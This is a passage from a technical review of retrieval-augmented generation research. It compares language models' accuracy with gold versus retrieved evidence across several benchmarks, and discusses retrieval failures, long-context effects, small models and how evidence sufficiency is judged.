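Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, lost 25.9 points even on questions where the retriever had put every gold page in the prompt. Those questions contribute 22.1 points (0.853 × 25.9) to its total gap on non-chart questions, which should be about 26 points (18.7 × 1.4), so they account for roughly 85% of the loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points on such questions, and they account for a similar share of its loss.

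The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much better search would help. If the retriever found every gold page but still returned three pages, and if losses on the missed questions then matched those on the covered ones, the overall gap would shrink to $G_c$. The strong model's gap in the example would fall from 8 points to 3. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap would stay at about 26 points, because its losses on covered and missed questions are nearly the same.

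The published figures for the strongest models are slightly inconsistent, however. Even the top of both ranges (4.2 and 39 points) gives an overall gap of only 9.3 points, while GPT-6 Astra's overall result implies about 10.5. The likely reason is that the split of 886 and 153 questions comes from ColQwen2, while these models used ColPali. Judging by its page recall, ColPali missed a gold page on at least 17% of the non-chart questions. A rate of around 20% would make the figures consistent, and missed pages would then matter even more for the strongest models.

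### How strong is the evidence for distraction?

Sourati and colleagues conclude, mainly by ruling out other explanations, that the extra pages interfere with the Gemini models' reading of the gold page. Both conditions used the same software, prompt and image resolution. On chart questions, where both conditions supply the same page, the difference disappeared, so the grading and the prompt are unlikely to be responsible. The errors also fit this explanation, since in 87% of them the model cited the gold page but took the wrong value from it.

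This is good evidence that the loss is related to the additional pages, but weaker evidence that the content of those pages distracts the model. Chart questions involve only one image, so they can't reveal a technical problem with prompts that contain several. For example, if a provider's software shrinks images when three arrive together, small text in a table becomes harder to read, and the result would look just like distraction. Nothing in the results suggests this fault, but the controls don't rule it out.

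A more direct test would add two irrelevant pages to the gold page and change nothing else. The *MTRAG* experiments on conversations did something similar with text passages, and GPT-4o lost much less there than the Gemini models did here.

The effect also seems specific to certain models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lost at most 4.2 points on covered questions, which isn't far above the 1.6-point difference GPT-5.4 showed with identical pages. The two Gemini models date from 2025, so their losses are weak evidence about newer Gemini models.

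### Finding some of the evidence and finding all of it

Most VELD-QA questions need only one page. When a question needs two or more, the retriever has more chances to miss one. ColPali's top three retrieved pages included 85% of the gold pages for single-page questions and 70% for multi-page ones.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* examines this problem on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about 609 news articles. Each of the 2,255 usable questions has two to four gold facts from different articles. The paper splits the articles into 6,296 passages of 256 tokens, ranks the passages with an OpenAI embedding model, and checks whether the top *k* include at least one of the gold facts or all of them.

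| Passages retrieved | Questions with any gold fact | Questions with all gold facts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 19% |
| 50 | 98% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 71% |

With ten passages, the retriever finds some useful evidence for 82% of the questions but all the evidence needed for only 19%. That drops to 8% for questions that require the model to infer an answer by linking facts. A developer who checks only whether the search returned a relevant passage would think the retriever was working well.

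A difference this large is what one would expect even from a fairly good retriever. Suppose it finds each fact with probability *p*, independently of the others. For a question with *n* facts,

$$P(\text{any}) = 1-(1-p)^n, \qquad P(\text{all}) = p^n$$

In the smaller sample used for testing models, ten passages contained about half of the individual gold facts. If each fact had an independent 50% chance of being found, a question with two facts would have a 75% chance of getting at least one and a 25% chance of getting both. With four facts, the chances would be 94% for at least one and 6% for all four. Real searches don't find facts independently, since one query has to match all of them at once, but the calculation shows how quickly the two chances diverge as the number of facts grows.

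The researchers then compared answers on 50 questions. In the gold condition, the model received every gold article plus 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in total. In the retrieved condition, it received the top passages from a search of all 609 articles. The prompt also required the model to cite its evidence.

| Model | Gold articles plus 20 others | 10 retrieved passages | 200 retrieved passages |
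|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 60% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 48% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 44% | 66% |

With ten passages, the gaps are 26 to 34 points. The sample is so small that each question is worth 2 points. If GPT-5's two scores came from independent samples, the 95% interval for its 26-point gap would run from about 9 to 43 points. Both conditions used the same questions, which usually makes the comparison more precise. Three open-weight models showed gaps of 13, 20 and 36 points on a larger set of 200 questions, so the gap itself is unlikely to be due to chance.

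The document pools also differ. The gold condition narrows 609 articles to a few dozen and guarantees that the right ones are among them, while the retriever has to search the full collection. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* states that the gap includes the difficulty of finding the right articles and doesn't measure whether long prompts are better than retrieval in general. But the gap might be larger if the gold condition left out the 20 irrelevant articles.

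Increasing the number of passages to 200 covers all the gold facts for 90% of the 50 questions, and the gaps shrink to between 8 and 12 points. Missing evidence might explain nearly all of the remaining gaps, because with 10% of the questions uncovered, the missed term in the splitting formula can contribute up to 10 points. But that 10% is only five questions, which is too few to separate missing evidence from distraction.

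A model can answer correctly even when retrieval misses some of the gold facts. Ten retrieved passages covered all the gold facts for only 28% of the 50 questions, yet GPT-5 answered 60% correctly, so it answered at least 32% correctly without the full set of labelled facts. It may have known some of the answers, guessed well, or found the same facts in passages without a gold label. The comparison didn't test GPT-5 without any passages, which would have helped to separate these explanations. The 28% is therefore an upper limit on the share of questions whose answers the retrieved gold facts can fully support, but not on accuracy.

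### A comparison with the same document pool

A second test in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* removes the difference between the pools. It uses QASPER, a dataset of questions about research papers on language processing. QASPER-MP, a new version created for this test, groups each gold paper with ten others and adds a short clue to the question, such as an author's surname or two or three words of the title. One condition supplied all 11 papers, and the other supplied only the three paragraphs from them that ranked highest for the question.

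All five models scored higher with the full papers than with retrieval when a language model graded their answers from 0 to 1. On the 38 answerable questions, the full papers' advantage over the better of two retrieval formats was 0.05 for GPT-5 and 0.13 for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. These differences are much smaller than those on MultiHop-RAG, and 0.05 amounts to only two questions. But three open-weight models showed the same pattern on 150 answerable questions, with advantages of 0.07, 0.16 and 0.24.

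These models answered better with full papers than with three paragraphs, even though the full papers included ten irrelevant ones and so had far more potential to distract. This suggests that missing a needed paragraph hurt their answers more than the extra text did.

Averaging over all 50 questions in the smaller test hides this result, because 12 of them have no answer in the paper and the correct response is to say so. With retrieved paragraphs in a plain list, the models refused to answer 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% when they had the full papers. Refusing is reasonable when the search has missed the right paragraph. But refusing also earned credit on the unanswerable questions, and as a result GPT-5 scored higher overall with retrieval (0.55) than with the full papers (0.48). Any benchmark that includes unanswerable questions should report the two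 groups separately, because otherwise a retriever can raise the overall score by missing the right paragraphs.

### Agents that search repeatedly

All of these systems search once. An agent can read the results, write a new query and search again, so it may find what it missed. This narrows the gap in several experiments, but the benefit depends heavily on the system.

Sourati and colleagues tested six systems more elaborate than plain retrieval on VELD-QA, all using GPT-5.4. On the questions that every system answered, plain retrieval scored 74.4% and gold pages scored 78.8%. The best of the six, SimpleDoc, starts with ten candidate pages, reranks them using page summaries, and can revise its query. It scored 3.5 points higher than plain retrieval, closing most of the 4.4-point gap, but cost 20 times as much. Most of that cost came from summarizing every page in advance.

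MDocAgent gained 2.2 points over plain retrieval at 2.6 times the cost. Two other systems had gains too small to distinguish from chance, and one of them, DocLens, cost 66 times as much as plain retrieval. The remaining two did worse than plain retrieval. One scored 12.9 points lower because it searched the text of the pages and missed values that appeared only in charts.

Part of MDocAgent's gain comes from better reading rather than better search. It also works from three retrieved pages, but several agents examine the text and images and check one another's answers. The gold score came from a single call to the model, so the same agents might well score higher than 78.8% with the gold pages.

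VELD-QA specifies which document to search. BrowseComp, a set of questions from OpenAI, is harder because the evidence may be anywhere on the web. For one question, the system must find the title of a publication about cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication appeared before June 2023 and had three authors, one of them an assistant professor in West Bengal and another with a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*. Searching for the whole question is unlikely to find the publication, and checking the answer requires separate pages about the authors.

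In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) made a gold condition possible by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find supporting pages. Student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking and correcting the results, which left 830 questions. Each question has an average of 6.1 "evidence documents", which together support the full answer. The annotators labeled as "gold" only the documents that contain the final answer, an average of 2.9 per question, so the full set of evidence documents corresponds to gold evidence in the other studies.

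When the full question was the query, the best retriever's top five results contained only 14.5% of the evidence documents. The table shows the accuracy of models that could search any number of times, using either BM25 or a stronger vector-based retriever. The later version of *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added the no-search results, for which the models answered from memory.

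| Model | No search | BM25 | Vector retriever | All evidence documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% | – |
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% | – |

GPT-4.1's gap is 58 points even with the better retriever, and Qwen3-32B's is 73. These are by far the largest gaps in any of the experiments. Both models could answer most of the questions when given the documents, but they were poor at finding them. Qwen3-32B averaged less than one search per question, despite instructions to use the search tool, while GPT-5 averaged about 22.

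Search explains only part of the gap, because agents saw just the first 512 tokens of each document they found. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open full documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. They also suspect that o3 and GPT-5 may have seen BrowseComp questions in training, since both answered about 20% or more of them without searching.

Newer agents do much better. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.4 with a system that searches long passages but returns only the most relevant snippet from each. The agent can ask for more of the surrounding text, and the system doesn't show it the same snippet twice. GPT-5.4 answered 94.9% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly and found 94.5% of the evidence documents, using about 17 searches per question. *CORE* did not test GPT-5.4 with all the evidence supplied, but that score could not exceed 100%, so the gap is at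 most 5.1 points.

Part of the improvement comes from the software around the model. With the same search index and GPT-5.4, two other systems scored 84.7% and 91.5%. The lower-scoring one returned about 26,000 tokens per search call, nearly eight times as many as CORE. It also made fewer searches, so shorter results may not be the only reason for CORE's advantage.

The near-perfect score also depends on a small collection that Chen and colleagues assembled around the questions. On a related benchmark with 6 million Wikipedia articles, the same agent scored 51.3% and found 57.9% of the labelled evidence. On 57 BrowseComp-Plus questions adapted to a collection of 553 million web documents, it scored 68.4% and found 20.4% of the labelled documents. The 20.4% understates how well it searched, because each question has about 117 labelled documents and many repeat the same facts. Neither benchmark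 has a gold condition, so the gap on them is unknown, but it could be large.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six open-weight models on BrowseComp-Plus with the same retriever and tools. Accuracy correlated almost perfectly with the share of evidence the models found (0.99, although from only six points). The best agents did not stand out by searching more often. The least accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, made a median of 33 searches and answered 38.0% of questions correctly, while GLM 5.1 made a median of 14 and answered 74.1% correctly.

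Within a single model, more searching seems to help at first. When Chen and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting from low to high, its searches increased from about 2 to 18 per question and its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 42.9%. The model also spent longer reasoning, which may account for some of the gain. The benefit shrinks as searches continue. Liu, Zhu and colleagues estimate that stopping after 20 searches would preserve 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy, assuming stopping early didn't change the answer.

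Liu, Zhu and colleagues also divided the errors according to whether the agent had found at least one document containing the answer. For five of the six models, the agent had found no such document in 52% to 64% of the errors. They class the rest as failures to use evidence, but this probably overstates the number of such failures, because the agent may have found only some of the evidence it needed, as with the news articles. In the bread example, an agent might find the publication but not the pages about its authors, and so have no way of knowing that it was the right one.

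Even when the right document appears in the search results, the agent may not read it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested Qwen3.5 and Nemotron on BrowseComp-Plus questions after putting a wrong answer into the conversation. When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the share of answer-containing documents found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (interval −5.0 to 6.0). In another test, they placed a document containing the answer at the top of the first results list. The agents saw its title and a short preview but often didn't open it.

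Pagadala and colleagues then put the decisive passage in the prompt and left the search tool available. Compared with a neutral passage, this raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. The test used only about 25 questions per model. Each model had previously answered all of its questions wrongly, so the gains would probably be smaller on a typical set. Nemotron's gain was limited partly because it kept searching. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the decisive passage from the start but used up its search budget without answering.

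## Wrong answers when the gold evidence is supplied

Even with the gold pages in its prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 fell 18 points short of a perfect score on VELD-QA. Some errors with gold evidence come from the model, which may misread a table or become less accurate in a long prompt. Others come from flaws in the test, such as a passage labeled gold that doesn't answer the question or a grader that rejects a correct reply. Such flaws probably explain much of the most pessimistic result so far, which comes from a study of small models.

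### Small models with the answer in the prompt

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. Developers like to pair small models with retrieval because they are cheap, can run on a user's own device, and store too little knowledge to do without documents. Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia.

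The models answered questions with no documents, with retrieved passages, and with an "oracle" passage. To find the oracle passage, Pandey searched a collection of 500,000 Wikipedia passages for one that contained the reference answer as a string of text. The main results cover only the 756 questions for which the collection held such a passage. Pandey did not test the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, with oracle passages.

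Pandey also split the questions into known and unknown for each model. A question is known if the model's answer exactly matched the reference without documents, and unknown otherwise. The split shows how often a passage supplies an answer the model lacks and how often it spoils one the model already has, two effects that an overall score combines. The table shows the percentage of exact matches. Without documents, every model scores 0% on its unknown questions and 100% on its known ones by definition.

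| Model | Unknown, retrieved | Unknown, oracle | Known, retrieved | Known, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.6 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.2 | 12.8 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.0 | 14.6 | 48.8 | 58.4 |

With a passage containing the answer, the 7B model got only 14.6% of its unknown questions right. On its known questions it lost 41.6 points. (The 360M model knew only 11 answers, so its last two figures mean little.)

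Whether documents help overall depends on how many questions of each kind there are:

$$\Delta_{\text{net}} = p_{\text{unknown}}\,\Delta_{\text{unknown}} + p_{\text{known}}\,\Delta_{\text{known}}$$

Here each *p* is a share of the questions and each Δ is the change in accuracy after adding documents. The 7B model knew 18.5% of the answers, which gives these effects in percentage points:

| Passages | Gain from unknown questions | Loss from known questions | Net effect |
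|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 0.815 × 8.0 = 6.5 | 0.185 × 51.2 = 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Oracle | 0.815 × 14.6 = 11.9 | 0.185 × 41.6 = 7.7 | +4.2 |

Retrieved passages made the model slightly worse, and oracle passages made it only slightly better. Passages can correct a model's wrong answers, but they can also lead it to get wrong what it would have answered correctly without them, so they help less the more a model already knows. If the rates of both effects stayed the same, retrieved passages would do net harm to any model that knew more than 13.5% of the answers, and oracle passages would do net harm to any model that knew more than 26%.

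The calculation is slightly off because the 18.5% appears to be a share of all 1,000 questions, while the accuracy figures cover only the 756 with an oracle passage. The published percentages and error counts imply that the 7B model knew 166 of those 756, or 22%. Using 22% gives net effects of −5.0 and +2.2 points.

Pandey concludes that models of this size are limited mainly by how well they use the context, and recommends that developers retrieve only when the model probably lacks the answer, choose a larger model, or train the small one to use documents.

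### What the wrong answers looked like

The four models made 2,588 errors when given oracle passages, and Pandey used automatic rules to sort these errors into six types. The examples below come from the 3B model.

| Error type | Share of the 3B model's errors | Question and reference answer | What the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 73% | What country is the Jutland Peninsula in? (Denmark) | That the peninsula is a body of water |
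| Wrong entity | 8% | Who directed *Schindler's List*? (Steven Spielberg) | Liam Neeson |
| Refusal | 7% | Who wrote the music for *Phantom of the Opera*? (Andrew Lloyd Webber) | That the context doesn't say |
| Correct but wordy | 6% | When was the Eiffel Tower built? (1889) | Between 1887 and 1889, in a full sentence |
| Partial match | 2% | What is the capital of Australia? (Canberra) | Canberra, with a remark about its history |

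Irrelevant text was also the most common error for the 7B model (61%), followed by refusals (24%). Pandey takes irrelevant text as a sign that the model ignored the passage.

### Was the evidence really gold?

Pandey's oracle passages are chosen by string matching, so a passage can contain the answer string without supporting the answer. For example, a list of handball results that mentions Denmark could serve as the oracle passage for the Jutland question. A model would then be right to reply that the context doesn't give Jutland's location, but the scoring counts that reply as a failure to use evidence.

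Such passages were probably common. The collection covered about 2% of English Wikipedia, so it was unlikely to include the article behind a given question, yet 76% of the questions had a matching passage. Most of the matches must therefore come from other articles. Some of those will state the needed fact, since the same fact can appear in several articles, but many may not. The better retriever's top 20 results contained the answer string for only 38% of the Natural Questions items and 31% of the HotpotQA items, so many of the oracle passages were too unlike the question for a search to rank them highly.

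Pandey acknowledges that some matches may be incidental, and reports that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of oracle passages changed accuracy by at most one point. That check would miss the problem if a third or half of the passages were irrelevant, because most of the irrelevant ones would remain after the drop.

Poor oracle passages would also explain why, for the 1.5B and 3B models, the loss on known questions was not significantly different with oracle and retrieved passages. Pandey infers that any added text causes the loss, whatever its quality, but similar losses would also be expected if many oracle passages were as irrelevant as the retrieved ones.

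*NanoKnow* (2026) tested small models from the nanochat family on SQuAD questions, giving them either the original SQuAD paragraph or a passage from their training data that contained the answer. Both kinds of passage raised accuracy considerably, but every model did better with the original paragraph.

Strict scoring explains less of the result. Counting wordy and partial answers as correct would raise the 7B model's score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%. Compression is harder to rule out as a cause. The four smaller models stored their weights in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which saves memory but loses some precision. Pandey also ran Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits on 200 questions, and it scored 24.0% with no documents and 16.5% to 17.5% with retrieved ones. Retrieved passages can therefore hurt an uncompressed model too, but this check doesn't show how such a model would score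 with gold evidence.

Splitting the questions by whether the model already knew the answer exaggerates both the gain and the loss. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and takes the test twice with no documents. The questions it gets right on the first run, about 50, are counted as known. On the second run, it gets about 25 of these wrong and about 25 of the others right. It seems to have lost 50 points on the known questions, though nothing has changed. Real models are more consistent than this, but a new prompt can still change answers the model was unsure of. A second run without documents, using different wording, would have measured this effect. The effect cancels out in the net figure, so that figure is more trustworthy than either the gain or the loss alone.

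### The same size of model with better evidence

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *OKBench*, using questions that GPT-4.1 wrote from news articles published in the previous 24 hours. The models could hardly have memorized these articles, which served as the gold evidence. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 100 questions and found that every answer matched its article.

On multiple-choice questions, most models above 3 or 4 billion parameters scored 90% to 95% with the article. Models of 1 billion parameters or fewer scored 55% to 60%, where guessing would give 25%. On open-ended questions, Qwen2.5 7B rose from 9.4% without the article to 89.6% with it, and Llama 3.2 1B rose from 2.8% to 74.7%. The scoring was nearly as strict as Pandey's, since a language model checked whether the first line of the reply matched the reference exactly, ignoring case and punctuation.

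*OKBench* is a very easy reading test because each answer is a short phrase copied from the article, and the question was written with that phrase in mind. Still, the difference between 14.6% and 89.6% for models of the same family and size is too large for compression or small changes in scoring to explain. Older 7B models also did well with gold evidence. In the Trento dialogue study, human raters accepted 70% to 80% of their answers about books and films when the prompt included the right plot summary.

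Pandey's experiment is therefore good evidence that loosely related text harms small models, even when it contains the answer string, but weak evidence that a 7B model can't use a passage that answers the question. Models of around 1 billion parameters do seem to have trouble with reading comprehension, though their higher score on open-ended questions suggests that the multiple-choice format causes part of it.

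### Tables that the model can see but not read

Large models also answer incorrectly when given gold evidence, and Sourati and colleagues found a way to test whether misreading is the cause. The gold pages in VELD-QA are images. For the table questions, annotators had copied the tables by hand into spreadsheets, so the researchers could add the cited table to the prompt as text alongside the page images. If a model had already read the page perfectly, the text would give it no new information.

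Transcribing the tables added 13.2 points to GPT-5.4's accuracy on table questions and 14.0 points to Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Written descriptions of the tables added only 5.6 points for GPT-5.4. The transcriptions helped most on questions that compare values, where they added 17.4 points.

Adding the transcriptions to the gold pages raised GPT-5.4's score on tables from financial reports from 27.7% to 68.5%, but raised its score on tables from academic documents by only 5.7 points. Other models also had difficulty with financial tables. With the gold pages, all nine models averaged 28.9% on financial tables and 74.3% on academic ones.

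The test slightly overstates the reading problem. Annotators transcribed only the tables they had selected, so the added text also indicates which table to use on a crowded page. Sourati and colleagues call the method a diagnostic rather than a deployable system, since a real system wouldn't have the relevant table identified in advance. Even so, a good automatic transcription of every table might recover part of the gain.

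Nearly a third of the answers to the financial questions were still wrong when the table was available as text. Some of these may be calculation errors. In the study's runs with gold pages, GPT-5.4 had extended reasoning turned off and wrote an average of 38 tokens per answer, which leaves little room to calculate a percentage change.

### The effect of a longer prompt

Models often receive gold evidence along with a lot of other text. *Hidden in the Haystack* (2025) found that models were nearly perfectly accurate when given only the gold document, but less accurate when a short gold document was placed in a longer context. The extra text might distract the model or make the evidence harder to find, but Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that length hurts performance even when neither happens.

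Du and colleagues took short problems that models usually solve and split each into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. The tasks were adding three variables from a list of 50, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval).

In a separate run, the model had to recite the evidence and question word for word, which tests whether it can still find them. With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, the same number as without filler, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%.

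Essays could still distract the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. Accuracy at 30,000 tokens still fell by at least 7 points on every task for both Llama and Mistral 7B. Moving the evidence to the end of the prompt, right before the question, didn't remove the loss. Finally, they masked the filler so the model could not use it. The only difference from the short prompt was then the distance between the evidence and the question.

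| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Du and colleagues link the loss to a bias in how models learn positions during training. The masked filler has no content, so distraction can't explain the loss here.

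Larger models were much less sensitive. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval, 1.0 on MMLU and nothing on adding variables. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on MMLU and 1.8 on HumanEval, stayed at 100% on adding variables, and gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. The results for Claude include a loss of 67.6 points on MMLU, but they are hard to rely on because the model version differs between the text and the table, and two of Claude's four rows are identical.

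These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones handle far longer prompts, at least on simple tasks. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* tested models on questions that required two facts hidden among thousands of unrelated ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of them correctly at every prompt length up to a million characters.

Having the model pick out the evidence before it answers can reduce the loss of accuracy. Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the relevant text and then solve the problem from the recitation alone, in a new, short prompt. On GSM8K problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added, this raised accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points from the same method on two document-based tests.

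Asking for citations may work in a similar way, because the model lists the supporting lines before it answers. On the news questions in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with the gold articles when it gave only an answer and 82% when it also had to cite lines. GPT-5 gained 4 points and Gemini 3 Flash lost 2, but with 50 questions, those changes are only two answers for GPT-5 and one for Gemini. Two weaker open-weight models lost 21 and 27 points on 200 questions, apparently because they struggled to cite and answer at the same time. The score with gold evidence therefore depends partly on the instructions.

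### Foreign-language evidence and disputed answers

In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made gold evidence harder to use by translating it. GPT-5.4 translated the evidence documents of BrowseComp-Plus into 11 other languages, from Chinese to Zulu, while the questions stayed in English. When each question's evidence was in a single assigned language, accuracy with all the evidence supplied fell from 90.4% to 77.6% for gpt-oss-20b and from 94.7% to 85.3% for gpt-oss-120b. The newer Qwen3.6 35B dropped only from 93.9% to 89.2%. Some of the loss may come from translation errors, though expert reviewers rated the translations above 4 out of 5 on average in every language.

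In medicine, it is less clear that all the remaining answers marked wrong are actually wrong. For *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 639 questions about what a doctor should do next, based on published reports of unusual cases. They changed details such as the patient's age so that the questions no longer matched the reports exactly, and eight physicians checked the results. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly from memory and up to 82% with retrieved reports.

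All the models still made many errors when the prompt included the source report. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.1 classify these errors and checked some by hand. For four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, over 40% of the errors involved doing a task other than the one asked for. A model might interpret the report correctly but recommend several treatments together or add later steps. MedGemma, a medical model, more often failed to extract or use the answer in the report (35% of its errors).

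The grader accepted an answer only if its main recommendation matched the procedure in the case report. This is a reasonable test of whether the model followed the evidence, and physicians agreed with the grader in 93% of the cases they checked. But a case report records what one team did for one patient, so the grader may reject a broader plan that is medically sound.

### Is the bottleneck retrieval or use?

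Pandey locates the bottleneck in how models use evidence, while *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, also from 2026, puts it in retrieval, as the title says. The two results are compatible. The errors a model makes with retrieved documents can be divided into those that disappear with gold evidence and those that remain:

$$1 - A_{\text{retrieved}} = (A_{\text{gold}} - A_{\text{retrieved}}) + (1 - A_{\text{gold}})$$

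The first term is the gold–retrieved gap, and "bottleneck" is in effect a name for whichever term is larger.

| Questions and model | Wrong with retrieved evidence | Wrong with gold evidence | Share of errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey's Wikipedia questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 76% | 91% |
| VELD-QA, Claude Opus 5.5 | 25% | 18% | 73% |
| MultiHop-RAG, GPT-5 | 40% | 14% | 35% |
| BrowseComp-Plus in English, gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 10% | 14% |

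Pandey's experiment and the one with GPT-5 differ most obviously in model size. Size matters, but it can't fully explain why 76% of the answers in Pandey's experiment were wrong, because a 7B model in *OKBench* answered nearly 90% of questions correctly when given the right article.

The tasks also differ, but retrieval was poor in both. Ten retrieved passages rarely contain all the facts that a MultiHop-RAG question needs, so gold evidence can add a lot. In Pandey's experiment, the top five results contained the answer string for about a quarter of the questions, so real gold evidence should have helped a great deal there too.

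The two papers' metrics widen the difference between their results. Pandey required an exact match, although the models often wrote full sentences. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* asked models to put the answer alone in a separate field, and it used a language model to grade the answers to its questions about research papers.

The definition of "oracle" evidence probably matters most. GPT-5 received every article that contained a gold fact, along with 20 others. Pandey's models received a passage that contained the answer string but might not be relevant to the question. Weak oracle passages shrink the gap between results with retrieved and gold evidence, and they inflate the number of errors that remain with gold evidence. Both effects make the models' use of evidence look like the bottleneck.

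Better retrieval can also narrow the gap between failures to retrieve evidence and failures to use it. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) studied agents that look up information they have stored earlier. In the simplest system, a better search method cut retrieval failures from 35.3% to 11.4% of questions, while failures to use the retrieved text stayed between 4% and 8% in every system tested. Retrieval failures were still more common, but by a much smaller margin.

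## Whether gold evidence is the best evidence for the model

Researchers usually treat the score with gold evidence as the highest a RAG system could reach. This claim makes sense only for a fixed collection of documents, where it means that no other selection from the collection would help the model more than the one the annotators marked. Without that restriction the claim is false, because a note giving the answer in the exact words of the reference answer would produce a higher score than almost any gold passage.

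Experiments so far disagree on whether gold evidence is the best evidence for the model. On VELD-QA, Sourati and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 did better with the gold pages than with the whole document or the results of any search system. But BART did better with retrieved passages than with gold ones on conversations about films, and raters in the Trento study scored task-oriented replies higher when the model was given retrieved passages instead of gold ones.

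### Relevant, sufficient and useful

Annotators mark evidence for relevance or sufficiency, but a model's score with gold evidence depends on how useful that evidence is to the model. A passage is relevant if it is about the subject of the question. A set of passages is sufficient if a careful reader could work out the answer from it. Evidence is useful to a model if it raises that model's chance of answering correctly.

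*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) uses the example question of when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director, another gives his birth year as 1969, and a third mentions an award the film won in 2019. The table adds three imaginary models that make no reading errors but have different prior knowledge.

| Passages supplied | Relevant | Sufficient | Useful to a model that knows neither fact | Useful to a model that knows only Bong's birth year | Useful to a model that knows both facts |
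|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Director | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Director and birth year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Many retrieval datasets label only relevance. In *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026) had GPT-4.1 check whether passages labelled relevant also contained evidence for an answer. It accepted 63% of them in SciFact, 43% in TREC-COVID and 19% in NFCorpus. GPT-4.1 was probably too strict, though. On another collection, two human annotators checked 14 passages that GPT-4.1 and two other models had all rejected. One annotator accepted 10 of them and the other accepted 11.

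### Judging sufficiency

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. The answer need not be correct, so a passage with the wrong birth year can still be sufficient, and a judge doesn't need a reference answer. But the context must include any information needed to connect it to the answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

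Joren and colleagues labelled large datasets by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. The model's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. Labels based on whether the context contained the reference answer as a string matched on 81%, which is better than the problems with string-matched oracle passages might suggest.

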